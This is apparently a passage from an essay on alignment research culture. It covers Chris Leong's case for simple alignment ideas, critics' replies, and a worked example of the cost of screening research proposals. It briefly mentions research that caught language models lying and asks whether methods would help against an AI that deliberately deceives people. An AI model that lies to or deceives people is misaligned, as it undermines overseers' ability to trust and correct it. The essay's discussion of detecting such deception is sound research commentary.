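Chris Leong asked Wentworth in 2022 why he considered the common ideas bad, and the following year made a broader case for simple ideas in the post *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Solutions*. On first becoming interested in alignment, Leong had encountered the belief that only a genius could make progress, and thought it still led people to overcomplicate things. The post lists recent results that came from simple methods. Researchers had caught language models lying by asking follow-up questions and running a basic statistical test on the answers. They had also changed a model's behaviour by recording its internal activity on one piece of text and adding that to its activity on another.

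The best example of a good idea that a dismissal could have lost comes from research on a model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers looked for a simple representation of the board inside the model and didn't find one. Neel Nanda later found it by asking whether each piece belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of whether it was black or white. Someone who treated the first result as a known objection would have told a newcomer not to bother looking.

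Leong also claimed that the problem of AIs taking instructions too literally, which had long seemed difficult, mostly went away when OpenAI trained a language model on human feedback. This counts in Hibbard's favour and weakens one of the older replies to newcomers.

Leong thought these methods were probably still very far from what the field needs, and acknowledged that one of them had been less successful than people had hoped. All of them also came from experiments. In more theoretical alignment work, Leong thought people had looked for simple solutions for long enough that they would probably have found any that existed.

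Joseph Bloom, who researches the internals of AI models, liked the post's encouraging tone but thought it left out the questions that matter most to sceptics: whether these methods would still work on much more capable models, whether some of them would mainly make AI more capable, and whether they would help with an AI that was deliberately deceiving people. Bloom wanted newcomers to consider these questions before putting a lot of effort into such research.

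Leong later used Manifund, a funding website, to ask for money for the post, arguing that even a 2% chance of prompting one more result of this quality would justify the request. Bloom replied that the field wasn't short of "ambitious, optimistic people" and said more results would be better than more posts promoting them. Leong had already admitted that a post saying alignment is easier than people think was likely to be popular, and might be overrated for that reason.

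Bloom's questions are good, but each is a reason to run another experiment rather than to dismiss an idea. The main limit of Leong's argument is that simple ideas don't necessarily come from newcomers. Nanda was an experienced researcher who knew which small change to try. The list shows that experts shouldn't reject a proposal for being simple, but it doesn't show that they have been rejecting good proposals from newcomers.

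### When the objection is the mistake

The Othello result also illustrates Radford Neal's worry that a standard objection may be wrong and that trainees used to accepting a mentor's objections won't notice.

Another commenter, GeneSmith, added that an error in the conventional wisdom becomes harder to notice once someone has heard a plausible explanation for whatever doesn't fit. GeneSmith also expected the most talented students to compete for places on a programme like Wentworth's, because they would see it as a fast track. The people best able to find an error would then be the first to hear the explanations that hide it. Wentworth referred GeneSmith to his answer to Neal, that he gives trainees little feedback on their ideas, and GeneSmith was satisfied.

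Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, had the impression that alignment research had suffered on average because too many people had trained themselves to imagine Yudkowsky's criticisms. Kulveit thought this habit led them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's own concepts.

Wentworth pointed to trainees who could predict his objections and still disagree with them, but conceded that this wasn't quite direct evidence that they had kept their own way of thinking. A trainee can disagree with the objections they predict and still describe every plan in the critic's terms. Someone who learned about alignment from Yudkowsky in 2006 might have argued with him about smiley faces without asking whether he was wrong about reinforcement learning.

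Kulveit's claim is also only an impression, and it would be hard to test. One could give trainees a published objection with a known flaw before and after such an exercise, and see whether they became better or worse at finding the flaw.

Bringing in people from other fields is a partial remedy. The senior scientist who could find no opening in alignment pointed out that outsiders lack experts' mistaken beliefs as well as their knowledge. Most of what experts believe in a healthy field is correct, so the scientist recommended pairing outsiders with experts instead of relying on outsiders alone. The pair could catch each other's mistakes, but only if the expert was willing to explain objections as well as state them.

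### What a screen costs

How carefully researchers should read the next proposal depends partly on how much time they would need to find one more good idea, so even perfect knowledge of past cases wouldn't settle the question. An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off clearer.

Suppose that 1,000 proposals arrive, 2 of them are valuable, and an expert who spends 20 minutes on a proposal recognises a valuable one 90% of the time. The expert would need 333 hours to read them all and would find 1.8 valuable ideas on average.

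Now suppose somebody first looks at each proposal for one minute and keeps 100 of them, including 90% of the valuable ones. The quick look takes about 17 hours and carefully reading the remaining 100 takes 33, for a total of 50 hours. On average, 1.8 valuable proposals get through the screen, and the expert recognises 90% of those, or 1.62.

The screen saves 283 hours and loses 0.18 of a valuable idea. Finding one more idea by reading everything would therefore cost about 1,570 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work. If a valuable idea would save the field more than that, researchers should read everything. The answer changes a great deal if the screen is worse than assumed:

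| Share of valuable proposals that the screen keeps | Total hours | Valuable ideas found | Hours per extra idea from reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 333 | 1.80 | n/a |
| 90% | 50 | 1.62 | 1,570 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.90 | 315 |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 50 | 0.18 | 175 |

A lenient screen is worth using if an expert can recognise a promising proposal in a minute. Otherwise it wastes time, because the expert would find more good proposals per hour by reading at random. Nobody knows which is true of alignment, since nobody has measured how well a quick look picks out valuable proposals.

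The number of valuable proposals is also a guess. If there were 20 in every 1,000 instead of 2, each extra idea would take about 157 hours to find even with the good screen, and reading everything would seem much more worthwhile. The Alignment Research Center rewarded 56 of the 197 proposals in its contest, but it did so for effort and partial progress on one narrow problem, so that rate is weak evidence of how many proposals would change anyone's research.

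The example also assumes that mistakes in the quick look are unrelated to mistakes in the careful reading. In practice, both may miss the same good proposals, for instance those that use unfamiliar vocabulary. The quick look would then lose fewer good ideas than the table shows, because the expert would have rejected many of them after a careful reading anyway. But the field would keep losing the same kind of idea, and more reading time from the same experts wouldn't help.

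Researchers can stop reading a proposal after a minute without telling the author that the idea fails. If they were wrong to stop, another reader may still catch the mistake. A short dismissal is slightly different from this kind of screening because it tells the author that the idea fails.

### Why remembered cases can't give a rate

Famous cases are a biased sample for estimating the rate of false rejection. People remember a dismissed idea if it later succeeds and forget the many that deserved to fail, which makes dismissals look worse than they are. But some good ideas may never have had a chance to succeed because the people who proposed them gave up after a harsh reply. Those mistakes leave no evidence, which biases the estimate in the other direction. We can't tell from the remembered cases which bias is larger.

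The three cases in this section are weak evidence because they all concern ideas that later attracted attention. They also involve unusual people. Hibbard had a university post and kept publishing for years after Yudkowsky criticised him, and Karnofsky, whose tool AI proposal got a long reply, had an audience of donors. Neither case is a good guide to what happens when a student with one idea gets a one-line answer.

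A random sample of rejected proposals would avoid this problem. LessWrong's public list of rejected posts could supply one, and experts could read the sample without knowing which posts the moderators had turned down. But valuable ideas are so rare that the sample would have to be large. Suppose the experts read 200 of the 900 proposals rejected in the example and found nothing valuable. The other 700 could still contain about a dozen valuable ones, because a random sample of 200 would miss all twelve about one time in twenty. To rule out even two or three with the same confidence, the experts would have to read well over half of the rejected proposals.

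A smaller study could still be useful if experts judged which rejected proposals deserved a second look. That would be easier than predicting which ideas will matter in ten years, which experts might disagree about. If one in 20 rejected proposals deserved a second look, the moderators would have a reason to screen less strictly. If only one in 500 did, they could be fairly confident that quick rejections seldom do the field much harm.
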